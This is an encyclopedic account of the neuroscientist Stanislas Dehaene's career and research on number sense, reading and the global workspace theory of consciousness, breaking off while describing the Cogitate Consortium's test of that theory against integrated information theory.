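# Stanislas Dehaene: career, research and public views

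## How did a mathematics student come to study the mind and brain?

Stanislas Dehaene (born 1965) is a French cognitive neuroscientist who trained in mathematics and studies how the brain handles numbers, written words and conscious thought. Since 2005 he has held the chair of Experimental Cognitive Psychology at the Collège de France, a public institution in Paris whose professors give free lectures open to anyone. Its calendar lists his lectures into spring 2027.

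### Versailles and the École normale

Dehaene grew up in Roubaix, an industrial town near the Belgian border. French students who aim for one of the country's selective higher schools usually spend two years after secondary school in a class that prepares them for a competitive entrance examination. Dehaene spent those years, 1982 to 1984, in the mathematics section of Sainte-Geneviève in Versailles, according to his *Curriculum Vitae* (2017). He then won a place in the mathematics section of the École normale supérieure (ENS), the Paris school that trains much of France's academic elite, and stayed until 1989. ENS students took their degrees at universities, and Dehaene received a master's in applied mathematics and computer science from the University of Paris VI in 1985.

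Dehaene gave up mathematics for the brain after his master's, according to Kunzig's 1997 magazine profile, *A Head for Numbers*, but his interest in the brain began earlier. At 18 he read *L'Homme neuronal* (1983, *Neuronal Man* in English), a best-seller by the neurobiologist Jean-Pierre Changeux. The *Le Monde* profile *Stanislas Dehaene, des neurosciences aux sciences de l'éducation* (2018) traces his passion for the brain to that book. He turned 18 in May 1983, so he was either still at school in Versailles or about to start his second year there. According to Holt's *New Yorker* profile, *Numbers Guy* (2008), he was attracted by the prospect of reconciling psychology with neuroscience. Dehaene was drawn to computer modelling and artificial intelligence, and he brought these interests to Changeux.

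### The models with Changeux

Dehaene and Changeux were publishing together by 1986, while Dehaene was still a student. Their first papers, written with physicists, used the mathematics of spin glasses, which are disordered magnets that can settle into many different stable arrangements. A network of simplified neurons can behave similarly, with each stable pattern of activity serving as a possible memory. In most models of the time, learning added new patterns to the network. Dehaene, Changeux and the physicist Gérard Toulouse instead modelled learning as selection, in which experience prunes the network's large initial stock of possible states. A 1987 network, inspired partly by birdsong, learned sequences in time. A 1989 network modelled tasks in which an animal must briefly remember where the experimenter hid food.

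Changeux and Dehaene (1998) later described the principle behind the more elaborate of these models. The network produces short-lived guesses, called "pre-representations", and reward signals from outside or inside the network stabilise the ones that work. Changeux was an expert on allosteric receptors, proteins whose response to one chemical signal depends on others, and in the models these receptors make the selection.

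The 1991 network illustrates the principle. It performs the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which neurologists have long given to patients they suspect of having frontal-lobe damage. The patient sees four reference cards: one red triangle, two green stars, three yellow crosses and four blue circles. The patient then gets another card, say three green circles, and has to put it with one of the four. It matches the stars by colour, the crosses by number and the blue circles by shape. The examiner chooses one of these rules but tells the patient only whether each placement is right or wrong. After ten or so correct placements, the examiner changes the rule without warning. According to Bock and Alexandre (2019), in *[Re] The Wisconsin Card Sorting Test*, a replication of the network, the test measures the patient's ability to adapt to these changes.

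Dehaene and Changeux began by working out what a good sorter needs. A sorter must drop a rule that has just drawn a "wrong". It also helps to remember which rules have failed, and to eliminate some by reasoning before trying them. Suppose there are three rules and each card matches any reference card in at most one respect. A sorter who switches at random to one of the other two rules after each failure will make, on average, one more error after the first (1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on). Remembering the failed rule reduces this to half an error. Reasoning helps when cards are ambiguous. Two green circles match the two green stars in both colour and number, so a "wrong" there rules out both and leaves only shape.

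The network's units are clusters of neurons. At the lower level, some clusters code the features of the card and others code the choice of a reference card. A higher layer has one cluster for each rule, and the active rule cluster determines which feature guides the choice. That cluster sustains its own activity and suppresses the other rule clusters, so the network keeps using the same rule as long as the feedback is "right". Feedback of "wrong" acts as negative reward and weakens the connections that sustain the active cluster. Its activity then collapses and another rule cluster takes over. The weakened connections take time to recover, which gives the network a crude memory that keeps it from returning immediately to the failed rule. To model the reasoning, Dehaene and Changeux added an "auto-evaluation" loop, which lets the network test candidate rules internally before acting on them.

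Damage to different parts should then produce different failures. If reward no longer reaches the rule clusters, the network will keep sorting by colour long after colour has stopped being the correct rule. Rougier and O'Reilly (2002) call this perseveration a hallmark of damage to the prefrontal cortex, the front part of the frontal lobes. If only the auto-evaluation loop is missing, the network still changes its rule but needs more errors to find the new one. Dehaene and Changeux reported that their damaged network reproduced the behaviour of patients with frontal lobe damage.

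This match is weaker evidence about the frontal lobes than it looked in 1991. A later review, *The Wisconsin Card Sorting Test and the cognitive assessment of prefrontal executive functions*, concluded that the traditional test does not distinguish frontal from non-frontal damage, and that people doing it show brain activity well beyond the frontal lobes. The analysis of what sorting the cards requires does not depend on the anatomy, though. Levine, in *Models of Complex Mental Functions*, sees the network as an attempt at more general powers of inference than the test requires. The same line of modelling led Dehaene and Changeux to their workspace theory of consciousness.

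### Mehler and the distance effect

Dehaene also learned to run experiments while he was modelling. He joined the Paris laboratory of the cognitive scientist Jacques Mehler and earned his doctorate under him in 1989 at the École des hautes études en sciences sociales (EHESS), a graduate school for the social sciences. He told Holt that he came to study numbers by "pure luck", because Mehler was working on how people understand them.

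The thesis was about the distance effect: people take longer to compare two numbers when the numbers are closer together. In 1967 the psychologists Robert Moyer and Thomas Landauer had people pick the larger of two digits by flipping a switch. Kunzig reports that every choice took at least half a second, and that choosing between 6 and 7 took over a tenth of a second longer than choosing between 1 and 9. This is odd, because everyone knows that 7 is more than 6, and a pocket calculator would need no extra time. Dehaene tried the task on some of the best mathematics students at the ENS, who were amazed to find that they slowed down and made mistakes when comparing 8 and 9. Training did not eliminate the effect.

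His explanation is that people convert the digits into something like lengths before comparing them. According to the English text of his inaugural lecture at the Collège de France (Dehaene, 2007), the internal quantity is noisy, so the brain samples it repeatedly. Each sample counts as a vote for "larger" or "smaller", and the person answers once the running total reaches a threshold in either direction. When two numbers are close, the votes conflict more, so the total takes longer to reach a threshold.

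The distance effect alone does not prove any of this. In 1976, the psychologist William Banks and his colleagues had proposed that people just label each number "large" or "small", using a boundary that shifts between trials. People answer immediately when the two labels differ but need extra time when they match. Close numbers get the same label more often, so they take longer to compare on average. This would explain the effect without internal lengths.

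In *Is Numerical Comparison Digital*, Dehaene, Dupoux and Mehler (1990) tested whether people compare two-digit numbers as whole quantities or digit by digit. They had people judge whether a number was larger or smaller than 55. Someone who compares digit by digit looks at the tens digit first and needs the units digit only if the tens digits match, so they should take equally long over 71 and 79. Someone who compares whole quantities should be faster with 79 because it is further from 55.

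In the first experiment 35 French volunteers sat in a dark room and saw a number every four seconds, 242 in half an hour, pressing a right-hand key for "larger" and a left-hand key for "smaller". An American team had already done much the same in English. French made a useful comparison because its number names are so irregular (70 is "sixty-ten", 80 is "four twenties"). Reaction times fell with the logarithm of the distance from 55, roughly

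RT = *a* − *b* ln |*n* − 55|,

where *n* is the number on the screen and *a* and *b* are constants. On a curve like this, moving from 2 away to 4 away saves as much time as moving from 20 to 40. The correlation was 0.91. Units mattered too: within a decade, each step closer to 55 cost about 2.6 milliseconds, against the 3.0 that the curve predicts. The pattern closely matched the English one, which suggested that the comparison does not run on number words.

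One result did not fit the idea that people compare numbers purely as quantities. They took 84 milliseconds longer to respond to 50 than to 49, while response times for other neighbouring numbers in that range differed by about 13 milliseconds. If people were comparing only quantities, moving from the forties to the fifties should not cause a jump. Further experiments found such jumps when the comparison number was 55 or 66, but not when it was 65, so they seem to be a side effect of particular digits.

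A subtler digit-by-digit account was also possible, in which people compare decades and units at the same time and the units interfere. When 79 is compared with 55, both digits indicate "larger", but with 71 the 1 indicates "smaller" and slows the answer. The units could therefore affect response times even if people never treated the number as a whole quantity. To test this, Dehaene and colleagues showed the units digit before the decades digit in the fourth experiment. If the units were interfering, showing them first should have changed their influence, but it did not.

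The 1990 paper discussed arguments for and against the whole-quantity view, but in his 2006 inaugural lecture Dehaene stated flatly that the brain does not decide by manipulating the digits. That seems too strong. Other psychologists have since argued that people do compare decades and units separately, perhaps in parallel with the whole quantity. Dehaene returned to the question in *Parallel and serial processes in number-to-quantity conversion* (Dotan and Dehaene, 2020). The paper drew on experiments in which people pointed to a two-digit number's place on a line, and traced how each digit affected the finger's movement from moment to moment.

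### Does it matter where?

After his doctorate, Dehaene stayed in Mehler's laboratory as a research scientist at INSERM, France's national institute for health and medical research. He had also begun to examine brain-damaged patients with the neurologist Laurent Cohen. He and Mehler disagreed about the brain, however. Mehler wanted to know how mental functions are organised in the abstract, and according to Holt he did not see the point of finding out exactly where in the brain they happen. There is a decent case for this view, because the same program can run on different machines, and a map of which chips are active would not reveal much about the program. Dehaene's own thesis had gone far in explaining how people make comparisons, and its experiments needed only a screen, two keys and a clock.

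Dehaene wanted to "bridge the gap" between psychology and neurobiology. He answered Mehler's kind of objection most fully in the inaugural lecture, where he rejected the split between hardware and software as "totally inadequate" for the brain, because every level from molecules upwards helps to determine how people think. He also argued that the real use of brain imaging is to show what form a mental representation takes, not to locate functions. His example was an old dispute over whether mental images resemble pictures or descriptions. When a person is asked to imagine an X, researchers can reconstruct a rough X from activity in the visual cortex. Dehaene thought that behaviour alone could never fully have settled the dispute.

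If he is right about that, brain data can sometimes choose between theories that fit the same reaction times, and Mehler's position is hard to maintain in its pure form. But that evidence came many years later, so Dehaene was taking a chance in the late 1980s. He also never came to think that imaging could replace experiments on behaviour. The same spot can be active in two tasks even though different neurons are involved, and he told Holt that psychology has to refine the idea of what the images will show.

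### Oregon, 1992–1994

The bet rested largely on one paper. Holt dates it to 1987, but the article that fits his description appeared in *Nature* in February 1988. In it, Steven Petersen, Michael Posner and colleagues at Washington University in St. Louis used positron emission tomography (PET) to measure blood flow. The experimenter injects a mildly radioactive tracer, the blood carries more of it to brain regions that are working harder, and detectors around the head pick up the radiation.

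A single PET picture is not much use, because the whole brain is always active. Posner's group therefore gave people a series of tasks, each adding a step to the one before, and subtracted each picture from the next. People stared at a small cross, then looked at nouns, then read nouns aloud, then said a verb to go with each noun ("eat" for "cake"). Looking at words added activity in visual areas at the back of the brain, speaking them added motor areas, and finding a verb added a region of the left frontal lobe. The Dutch physiologist Franciscus Donders had used the same logic on reaction times in the 1860s, subtracting the time for a simple task from the time for a harder one to get the duration of the extra step. For someone trained in Mehler's laboratory, this was a familiar kind of psychology applied to brain images. Dehaene remembered reading the paper and then debating it with Mehler.

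Posner had since moved to the University of Oregon, in Eugene, and Dehaene was a postdoctoral fellow there from 1992 to 1994. Eugene was small, and it was the only place where he ever saw sixty-year-old hippies in tie-dyed shirts. He found it strange that some of the most exciting results in the field were coming from there.

PET is poorly suited to studying half-second decisions because it measures blood flow, which takes seconds to change. Functional MRI, which arrived in the early 1990s, has the same limitation. It needs no radioactive tracer, since it uses the magnetic properties of blood, which vary with the oxygen it carries, and it can locate activity to within a few millimetres. Electroencephalography (EEG) uses electrodes on the scalp to track the brain's voltage changes by the millisecond, but it can only roughly locate their source.

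In *Localization of a Neural System for Error Detection and Compensation* (1994), Dehaene, Posner and Don Tucker used EEG to look for the source of a brain signal that accompanies errors. People who hit the wrong key in a fast task often know it at once, and Gehring and colleagues had linked this to the signal in *A Neural System for Error Detection and Compensation* (1993). The signal was larger when people put accuracy ahead of speed, and it was related to their attempts to correct themselves. From the voltages across the scalp, Dehaene, Posner and Tucker calculated that its probable source was the anterior cingulate cortex, on the inner surface of the frontal lobes. Many arrangements of sources can produce the same voltages, so a location obtained this way depends on the assumptions of the calculation and needs support from other methods.

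Mehler also took part in imaging research. In 1993 he and Dehaene, with other researchers, published a PET study of how the cortex handles speech.

Dehaene's CV and an earlier version from 2007 both list the fellowship as ending in 1994. Kunzig wrote in 1997 that Dehaene did research in Paris until the end of 1996 and then led an INSERM team in nearby Orsay. Some biographies instead date his return to France to 1997, probably because of his promotion to research director at INSERM, which the CV puts in that year.

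## What did Dehaene find out about numbers and reading?

### Three patients

In September 1989, Dehaene and Laurent Cohen examined a former salesman, whom they called Monsieur N., at the Salpêtrière hospital in Paris. A brain haemorrhage three years earlier had left him with an enormous lesion in the rear half of his left hemisphere. When Dehaene asked him what 2 plus 2 was, he answered 3.

His answers were never wildly wrong. He might also say 5, but not 9 or 47. He thought that a year had about 350 days and that a dozen eggs was "six or ten". According to Holt's *Numbers Guy*, N. could not recognise a 5 shown briefly, but given a few seconds he named it by counting up from 1. Yet he said that 8 was larger than 7 much faster than he could have counted. He could also say whether a number was above or below 55, and made mistakes only when it was very close to 55. Dehaene (2002) later wrote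 that N. could not tell whether 2 + 2 was 3, 4 or 5, but knew it was less than 9.

Dehaene inferred that exact calculation and a rough sense of quantity depend on different brain circuits. The case of N., a patient with a brain lesion, could not establish this alone. Comparing two numbers may be easier than adding them, in which case any large injury would impair addition first. N.'s lesion was also too large to show where in the brain either ability is located.

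Two later patients had much smaller lesions. M., a retired artist, had apparently lost blood flow to his right parietal lobe, towards the upper rear of the brain, during heart surgery. He was left-handed, and Dehaene and Cohen presumed that his brain was a mirror image of the usual one. When they asked what number falls between 2 and 4, he said, "I have no idea--maybe 7?" He got 80% of such questions wrong, though he had no trouble saying what comes between Tuesday and Thursday. They stopped the subtraction test after he failed on 3 minus 1. He could still recite the multiplication table.

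Madame B., a retired schoolteacher of 60, showed the opposite pattern. Her lesion was in the left basal ganglia, structures deep in the brain that help run well-practised sequences. She could no longer recite the alphabet or the Lord's Prayer and had lost her multiplication tables, but she subtracted normally and knew at once which number lies between 2 and 4.

Neuropsychologists call this pattern a double dissociation. If subtraction were simply harder than multiplication, that would explain M.'s results but not B.'s, and the opposite assumption would explain only B.'s. So the two operations must rely on at least partly different processes. Dehaene and Cohen proposed that people store multiplication facts as strings of words but work out subtractions using quantities.

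A double dissociation does not show that each operation has its own centre, or that the division is inborn. Even computer networks without separate modules can produce one when researchers damage them in different places. The split may also depend on how people learned their tables. Dehaene told Kunzig that French classes used to chant the tables together, and that his colleagues in Britain and America doubted the role of words.

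The proposal also implied that a lesion that ruins addition should damage multiplication or subtraction as well, because adults can add from memory or by working with quantities. In 2001 the neuropsychologists Natasja van Harskamp and Lisa Cipolotti described a patient who had trouble only with addition, so Dehaene and Cohen's scheme explains M. and B. well but not every patient.

Brain imaging pointed to the same location as M.'s lesion. In one experiment, Dehaene's group mapped the parietal lobe in half an hour by having people move their eyes, point, grasp, use language and do sums such as 13 minus 4. An area that responded to number lay in the middle of the areas for the other tasks, inside a deep fold called the intraparietal sulcus. Dehaene, Molko and colleagues reported in *Arithmetic and the brain* that this fold is active in all number tasks.

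### Neurons tuned to number

Studies of patients and brain scans don't show how neurons could represent a quantity. In 1993 Dehaene and Changeux published a neural network model that estimates the number of objects in view. People do this almost perfectly for up to three or four objects, an ability psychologists call subitizing.

One large object can stimulate the eye as much as several small ones, so adding up raw stimulation wouldn't give the number of objects. The network's first stage therefore has units for each position and size, which turn every object, large or small, into roughly the same amount of activity. A second stage adds up this activity. Its units have different thresholds, so one starts firing at about three objects and another at about four. The first of these excites the "three" unit in the last stage and the second inhibits it, so the "three" unit fires most for three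 objects and less for two or four. Units for larger numbers respond to a wider range of numbers, which makes 7 and 8 harder to tell apart than 2 and 3.

Holt writes that these number neurons were purely theoretical at the time, although a 1970 paper had reported a handful in cats. In 2002 two teams found them in macaque monkeys. Andreas Nieder, David Freedman and Earl Miller trained monkeys to compare displays of one to five dots, and found neurons in the prefrontal cortex that each fired most for one number. A Japanese team found neurons in the parietal lobe that tracked how many times a monkey had repeated a movement. Nieder later found number neurons in monkeys that had never been trained on number tasks, so the training had not created them.

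Dehaene told Holt that with such predictions psychology had become "a little more like physics". That is a bit generous, because although the recordings support the last stage of the model, other kinds of wiring could produce the same tuning. The second stage got some support in 2007, when another American team found parietal neurons whose firing simply rose or fell with the number of dots.

In 1997 Dehaene also guessed that these neurons might lie in numerical order along the cortex, as a literal number line. In 2013 Ben Harvey and colleagues found an ordered map for small numbers of dots. For *A cortical semantic map integrates fractions and integers in the human brain* (2026), Valério, Dehaene and colleagues scanned adults while they compared written whole numbers and fractions, and found that a single map in the parietal cortex covered both. However, the adults were educated, so schooling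 could have built the map, and they were comparing magnitudes, so it may not appear when people use numbers for other purposes.

The link between number and space also appears in behaviour. Dehaene found that people responded better to large numbers with a key on the right and to small numbers with a key on the left. When they crossed their hands, the advantage still depended on the side the key was on, not on which hand pressed it. Culture seems to set the direction, because the effect was weaker in Iranians who had grown up reading from right to left.

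### *The Number Sense* and the problem of size

Dehaene brought this work together in *The Number Sense* (1997), published in French as *La Bosse des maths*. In *What Are Numbers, Really?* (1997), an essay about the book, he compared number to colour. In his view, evolution gave many animals a rough grasp of quantity because it helps them track predators and choose where to feed. Humans added symbols, which made exact numbers possible, and arithmetic rests on both.

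Much of Dehaene's evidence came from animals and babies. Rats can learn to press one lever after two events and another after four, whether the events are sounds or flashes. The psychologist Karen Wynn hid a Mickey Mouse doll behind a screen in front of five-month-olds and then added a second doll. When the screen dropped, the babies looked at two dolls for about 13 seconds, and at a single doll for about half a second longer. That is a small difference from which to conclude that babies can add, but other researchers, including Dehaene, have reproduced the result.

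The main objection is that animals and babies may be responding to something other than number. Suppose a display has *N* dots, each of area *a*. The total area is

*A* = *N* × *a*.

An experimenter can't change the number of dots in a display and hold everything else fixed. If four dots become eight of the same size, the total area doubles. To keep the total area constant, each dot has to shrink to half the area. The eight dots also have to be either more crowded than the four or spread over a larger space.

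Dehaene replied in the same essay that the experiments had carefully controlled every other physical parameter. Experimenters can do this only across a series of displays, keeping dot size constant in some trials and total area constant in others, so that neither is a reliable guide to the answer. A critic can still argue that subjects switch between cues or combine them. Experiments that combine sounds and pictures are harder to explain away, since a series of sounds has no area or density on a screen. In 2009 Véronique Izard and colleagues played newborns sequences of 4 or 12 syllables, and the babies looked longer at pictures with the matching number of shapes. It is hard to see what cue other than number they could have used, at least for numbers this far apart.

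Older children confuse number with size in some tests. In *Le cerveau calculateur*, Dehaene (2010) recounts how the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget showed children a row of flowers and a row of vases. The children agreed that there were equally many, but when Piaget spread the flowers out, they said that there were now more flowers. Piaget concluded that young children have no stable concept of number. Dehaene thinks the test is biased. In an experiment that Dehaene's supervisor, Mehler, published with Thomas Bever in 1967, two-year-olds choosing between two rows of sweets tended to take the row with more sweets, even when it was shorter.

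### The Mundurukú

If the rough sense of number is inborn and exact arithmetic needs symbols, people with few number words should have that rough sense but little exact arithmetic. The linguist Pierre Pica, with Cathy Lemer, Izard and Dehaene, tested this among the Mundurukú, an indigenous people of the Brazilian Amazon, and published the results in *Science* in 2004. The Mundurukú language has number words only up to about five, and speakers use them loosely. When they saw five dots, they used the word for five in 28% of trials.

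The researchers used a computer to test 55 Mundurukú speakers and 10 French controls. In one task, people judged which of two clouds of 20 to 80 dots had more. In an addition task, two groups of dots disappeared into a can, and people said whether the can held more dots than a third group. The Mundurukú did well on both tasks, and were about as precise as the French at addition.

In the exact subtraction task, some dots went into the can, some came out, and people had to say or point to how many remained. The answer was always 0, 1 or 2, so nobody needed words for large numbers to give it. In a chart that Dehaene (2017) showed in a lecture, the French made few errors at any starting number, while the Mundurukú got steadily worse as the starting number rose towards eight.

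This is good evidence that people can do approximate arithmetic without number words. The evidence that they need number words for exact arithmetic is weaker, because the two groups also differed in schooling, experience with tests and the habit of counting. Pica and colleagues thought that a counting routine might matter more than the words.

In a later experiment, people placed numbers on a line. American adults spaced them evenly, but the Mundurukú spaced small numbers farther apart than large ones, roughly on a logarithmic scale. They did this with dots, sounds and spoken number words. On a logarithmic line from 1 to 10, the midpoint is about 3.2 (the square root of 10), compared with 5.5 on an evenly spaced line. The result suggests that people learn to space numbers evenly.

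### An area for written words

Reading is a harder cultural skill to explain by evolution, since no animal reads and writing is only about 5,000 years old. Yet the idea that a particular part of the brain handles reading is old. In 1892 the neurologist Jules Déjerine described Monsieur C., who could still write but could no longer read after a lesion at the lower rear of the brain (Fernandes and Kolinsky, 2015, *The impact of learning to read on visual processing*). Déjerine claimed that the brain has a centre for the look of words. Carl Wernicke, a leading neurologist of the time, fiercely opposed this claim, and Yeatman and White (2021) trace the modern dispute back to their disagreement.

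In 2000, Cohen, Dehaene and colleagues re-examined how the brain processes written words. Each hemisphere first receives what a person sees on the opposite side, so the researchers flashed words on the left or right and tracked the response with functional MRI and EEG. The response began in the opposite hemisphere, but within about 200 milliseconds it reached the same small region of the left visual cortex, whichever side the word had been on. The team called this region the visual word form area. In two patients with damage to the rear connections between the hemispheres, words on the left did not activate the region, and the patients had difficulty reading them.

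Cathy Price and Joseph Devlin objected in *The Myth of the Visual Word Form Area* (2003) that the region is not specific to words. It is also active when people name pictures or colours or repeat spoken words, and when blind people read Braille. Damage to it rarely affects reading alone. On this view, the region has a more general function and its name is misleading.

Cohen and Dehaene replied in 2004 that a brain region can be specialised for reading even if it also responds to things other than words. They pointed out that the reading region is in nearly the same place in every reader, that it responds more to plausible letter strings than to implausible ones, and that people who lose it can no longer read fluently. They also suspected that ordinary scans were too coarse to distinguish groups of neurons there.

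Higher-resolution scans have largely confirmed that suspicion. In 2023, a team including Zhan, Pallier, Dehaene and Cohen scanned 21 English-French bilinguals at a resolution of 1.2 millimetres. The area consisted of several small patches that were highly selective for reading, and English and French activated nearly the same ones. Ten English-Chinese bilinguals had extra patches that responded to Chinese writing and to faces, but not to English writing.

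So part of Price and Devlin's objection no longer holds, because some cortex in this region strongly prefers written words. The patches do not weaken their later argument that the region's function depends on constant exchange with language areas. Cohen and Dehaene do not think the area reads on its own either. In *Ventral and Dorsal Contributions to Word Reading*, they attribute fluent reading to close cooperation between this visual route and a second one through the parietal lobe. In *The reading brain*, Ghuman, Fiez and Boring (2026) treat the area as a key junction between vision and language, and say that researchers have long debated how visual networks retune themselves for reading.

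### FORM and FROM

The reading system has to track the order of letters to tell FORM from FROM, and it has to recognise FORM anywhere on the page. In 2005 Dehaene, Cohen and colleagues proposed that neurons detect pairs of letters, such as an E somewhere to the left of an N.

Dehaene has since moved towards a different answer. He and Aakash Agrawal, a researcher in his laboratory, took artificial neural networks that could already recognise objects and trained them to recognise words. In *Cracking the neural code for word recognition in convolutional neural networks* (2024), they reported that some units came to respond to a particular letter at a particular place in the word, counted from its beginning or end. This code distinguishes FORM from FROM because the R is third in FORM and second in FROM. The early layers still coded a letter's position on the screen, and the code changed gradually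 from layer to layer.

In *Dissecting the cortical stages of invariant word recognition* (*PNAS*, 2025), the two then looked for the same change in people, using functional MRI to locate it and magnetoencephalography, the magnetic counterpart of EEG, to time it. Early visual areas mostly coded a letter's place in the field of view, while higher areas, including the visual word form area, coded its place in the word. The first code dominated from 60 to 200 milliseconds after the word appeared, and the second emerged between 220 and 450 milliseconds. The change was incomplete, because the word's position on the screen still strongly influenced the signal throughout. The brain therefore seems to carry both kinds of information at once.

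### Neuronal recycling

Dehaene explained why the reading area is where it is in *Les neurones de la lecture* (2007), published in English as *Reading in the Brain* (2009). In his account, which he calls neuronal recycling, evolution had no time to produce a circuit for reading, so learners take over cortex that already does something similar. This cortex recognises objects whatever their size or position, partly from the junctions where their edges meet, which look like T, L or Y. He argues that scripts also adapted to the brain, as people settled on shapes that are easy for it to tell apart.

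The idea also explains why children who are learning to write often reverse letters. Treating mirror images as the same thing is useful for recognizing most objects, such as a tiger seen from its left or right side, but a reader has to unlearn this to distinguish b from d.

If reading takes over part of the cortex, the functions already there might lose some space. Dehaene and colleagues looked for this in a 2010 *Science* study of 63 adults in Brazil and Portugal, of whom 10 could not read, 22 had learned as adults and 31 had learned as children. The researchers scanned the participants' brains while they listened to speech and looked at sentences, faces, houses, tools and checkerboards. The better people read, the more strongly their visual word form area responded to writing. Literacy was also associated with stronger responses in early visual areas and in a region that processes the sounds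 of speech. Most of these differences were present in people who had learned to read as adults.

In the reading area itself, readers responded slightly less to faces than non-readers did. According to the review *Mirror-Image Equivalence and Interhemispheric Mirror-Image Reversal*, Dehaene's team speculated that face perception might suffer as literacy develops. That speculation goes further than the finding, which was a difference in brain responses. Readers and non-readers also differ in much besides reading, including schooling and income. The 22 late learners partly address this problem, because they had also missed school as children, but a comparison between adults cannot show what happens as one person learns.

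In *The emergence of the visual word form*, Dehaene-Lambertz, Monzalvo and Dehaene (2018) instead scanned ten six-year-olds six or seven times each, before and during their first year of school. Spots that responded to words appeared within the first months of school. Those spots had previously responded weakly to tools, not faces, and they kept this response after the children learned to read. The researchers revised the hypothesis to say that reading develops in cortex that has no strong specialty yet and leaves established functions alone. The word "recycling" therefore suggests more of a loss than the evidence supports. The sample was small, but repeated scans of the same child are better suited to this question than the 2010 comparison.

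Adults' brains can still change when they learn to read. In a 2014 lecture, Dehaene reported that a bundle of fibres connecting language areas was better organised in readers, including those who had learned late. He writes in *Mathematical brains*, an excerpt from his book *Seeing the Mind*, that we don't yet know how individual neurons become tuned to writing.

### Mathematics in the first years of school

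Dehaene similarly claims that school mathematics builds on brain circuits that already handle quantity and space. On 22 July 2026 the CEA and France's national research centre, the CNRS, announced a study of young children that he directed with Ghislaine Dehaene-Lambertz (CNRS, *Le circuit cérébral des mathématiques existe dès la maternelle*, 2026). He is last author on the paper, *Initial organization and progressive expansion of the math-responsive brain network* (Morfoisse, Becuwe and colleagues, 2026).

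The team scanned 53 children aged five or six from schools in low-income areas north of Paris. They scanned 46 of them again a year later and 35 a third time. In the scanner, the children heard sentences and judged whether each one was true. The sentences were about mathematics ("Three plus three is six"), general knowledge ("The ant is a black insect") or people.

At every age, mathematical sentences activated much the same network in children as in adults, including the intraparietal sulcus on both sides. This network became more selective for mathematics over the three years. Mostly the same spots responded more strongly, though there was modest evidence that new ones also began to respond. But the more the children improved on a particular mathematical sentence, the more the response to that sentence tended to fall.

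The press release adds that the brain's "map" of mathematical concepts becomes richer, and each concept takes a more distinct place in it. In the paper, however, Morfoisse and colleagues call their interpretation tentative. The increase was small and did not remain significant in any single brain region after statistical correction. The children also rarely finished the test, completing on average about one and a half of its four parts in the first year.

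The finding that the network exists before first grade is better supported, but it does not show that children are born with it, because French children start nursery school at three and hear about numbers and shapes at home. The team also could not separate the effects of age and schooling, which were highly correlated (0.92). Nobody yet knows whether the newly recruited spots did something else first, as recycling would predict.

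## What is his theory of consciousness, and what does he say about machines?

Dehaene's theory of consciousness is about what happens in the brain when a person becomes aware of something and can talk about it. People don't notice most of what their brains do. A reader notices the word FORM, for example, but not their brain putting its letters in order.

### The workspace

The idea began with the psychologist Bernard Baars. In *A Cognitive Theory of Consciousness* (1988), he described the mind as a collection of specialized systems, such as those for vision, language and movement, which work in parallel and mostly in isolation. As VanRullen explains in *Tester nos théories cognitives avec l’Intelligence Artificielle (IA) moderne*, these systems compete for access to a shared workspace, and whatever gets in becomes available to all of them.

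Baars's account was mainly psychological. In 1998 Dehaene, Michel Kerszberg and Changeux proposed neurons that could implement it, in a model that grew out of the earlier card-sorting network. These neurons have long axons that link distant parts of the cortex, and they are especially common in the prefrontal and parietal lobes. In his 2026 lecture *Qu’est-ce que la conscience et quels sont ses mécanismes cérébraux ?*, Dehaene still dates the theory to 1998.

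The 1998 paper simulated the Stroop task, in which a person sees the word RED printed in green ink and has to say "green". Reading is so automatic that the specialized processors would produce "red" on their own. The workspace neurons have to keep the instruction active and suppress the word. In the simulation, they became active while the task was new, their activity dropped once it was routine, and it rose again after an error.

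Suppose a word flashes on a screen. Visual and language areas start processing it unconsciously, while other areas process sounds, posture and other information. If the word's signal is strong enough and the person is paying attention, activity in the long-range network jumps after about a quarter of a second. Dehaene calls this jump ignition. The workspace neurons excite one another and send signals back to the areas that supplied the word, so the activity sustains itself. While it lasts, it keeps competing information out of the network, and any specialized processor can use the word. Some of these processors produce speech, which is why the person can report having seen the word.

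Because the workspace takes one thing at a time, the theory also explains some odd failures of awareness. People busy with one task can fail to see someone walk past in a gorilla suit. Dehaene uses this example in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), written with Lionel Naccache, a neurologist who has worked on the theory since the 1990s. When two tasks come in quick succession, awareness of the second can lag by hundreds of milliseconds.

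Dehaene set out the theory at book length in *Consciousness and the Brain* (2014). The theory holds that being conscious of something consists in information about it entering the workspace, "nothing more, nothing less", as Dehaene and Naccache put it. This is a stronger claim than that ignition accompanies consciousness.

### Seen and unseen words

In 2001 Dehaene, Naccache, Cohen and colleagues compared the brain's response to words that people could and could not see. Each word appeared for 29 milliseconds. People could read it when blank screens came before and after it, but when patterns of shapes came just before and after it, they saw only the shapes.

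Functional MRI showed that the unseen words still activated parts of the left visual cortex, including the reading area, and a region near the motor cortex. Words that people saw activated these regions much more strongly, and also activated parietal and prefrontal areas where the unseen words had no detectable effect. An unseen word also reduced the reading area's response to the same word shown visibly right after it, even when one was in capitals and the other in lower case. So the brain had identified the letters, not just their shapes, without the person knowing a word was there.

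This is good evidence that much of reading happens unconsciously, but weaker evidence that the frontal and parietal activity makes a word conscious. People could report only the words they saw, so some of that activity might come from preparing to report them. In 2021 Claire Sergent and colleagues tried to remove this confound by playing sounds at the threshold of hearing, including to listeners who had nothing to report. The same sound produced a large, sustained response on some trials and little on others, as ignition predicts.

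In Dehaene's theory, consciousness depends on whether brain activity spreads and lasts, not just on where it occurs. In *What is consciousness, and could machines have it?*, Dehaene, Lau and Kouider (2017) cite experiments in which invisible stimuli influenced prefrontal circuits that select tasks or hold back a movement, but they say these effects tend to be small, variable and short-lived.

### A test against a rival

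The best-known rival to the workspace theory is neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory. It identifies consciousness with the way a system's parts act on one another as a single whole, and it predicts that the relevant activity occurs towards the back of the cortex. Supporters of both theories agreed on predictions in advance, and other laboratories tested them. The group, the Cogitate Consortium, published its results in *Nature* in 2025.

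The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like symbols for half a second, a second or a second and a half. Researchers recorded their brain activity with MRI, magnetoencephalography or, in epilepsy patients, electrodes already in their brains. The workspace theorists predicted that prefrontal activity would carry information about what people saw. They expected a burst there when a picture appeared and another when it vanished, since the contents of consciousness change both times. They also predicted brief synchrony between frontal and visual areas. Integrated information theory predicted activity and synchrony at the back of the brain for as long as the picture stayed on screen.

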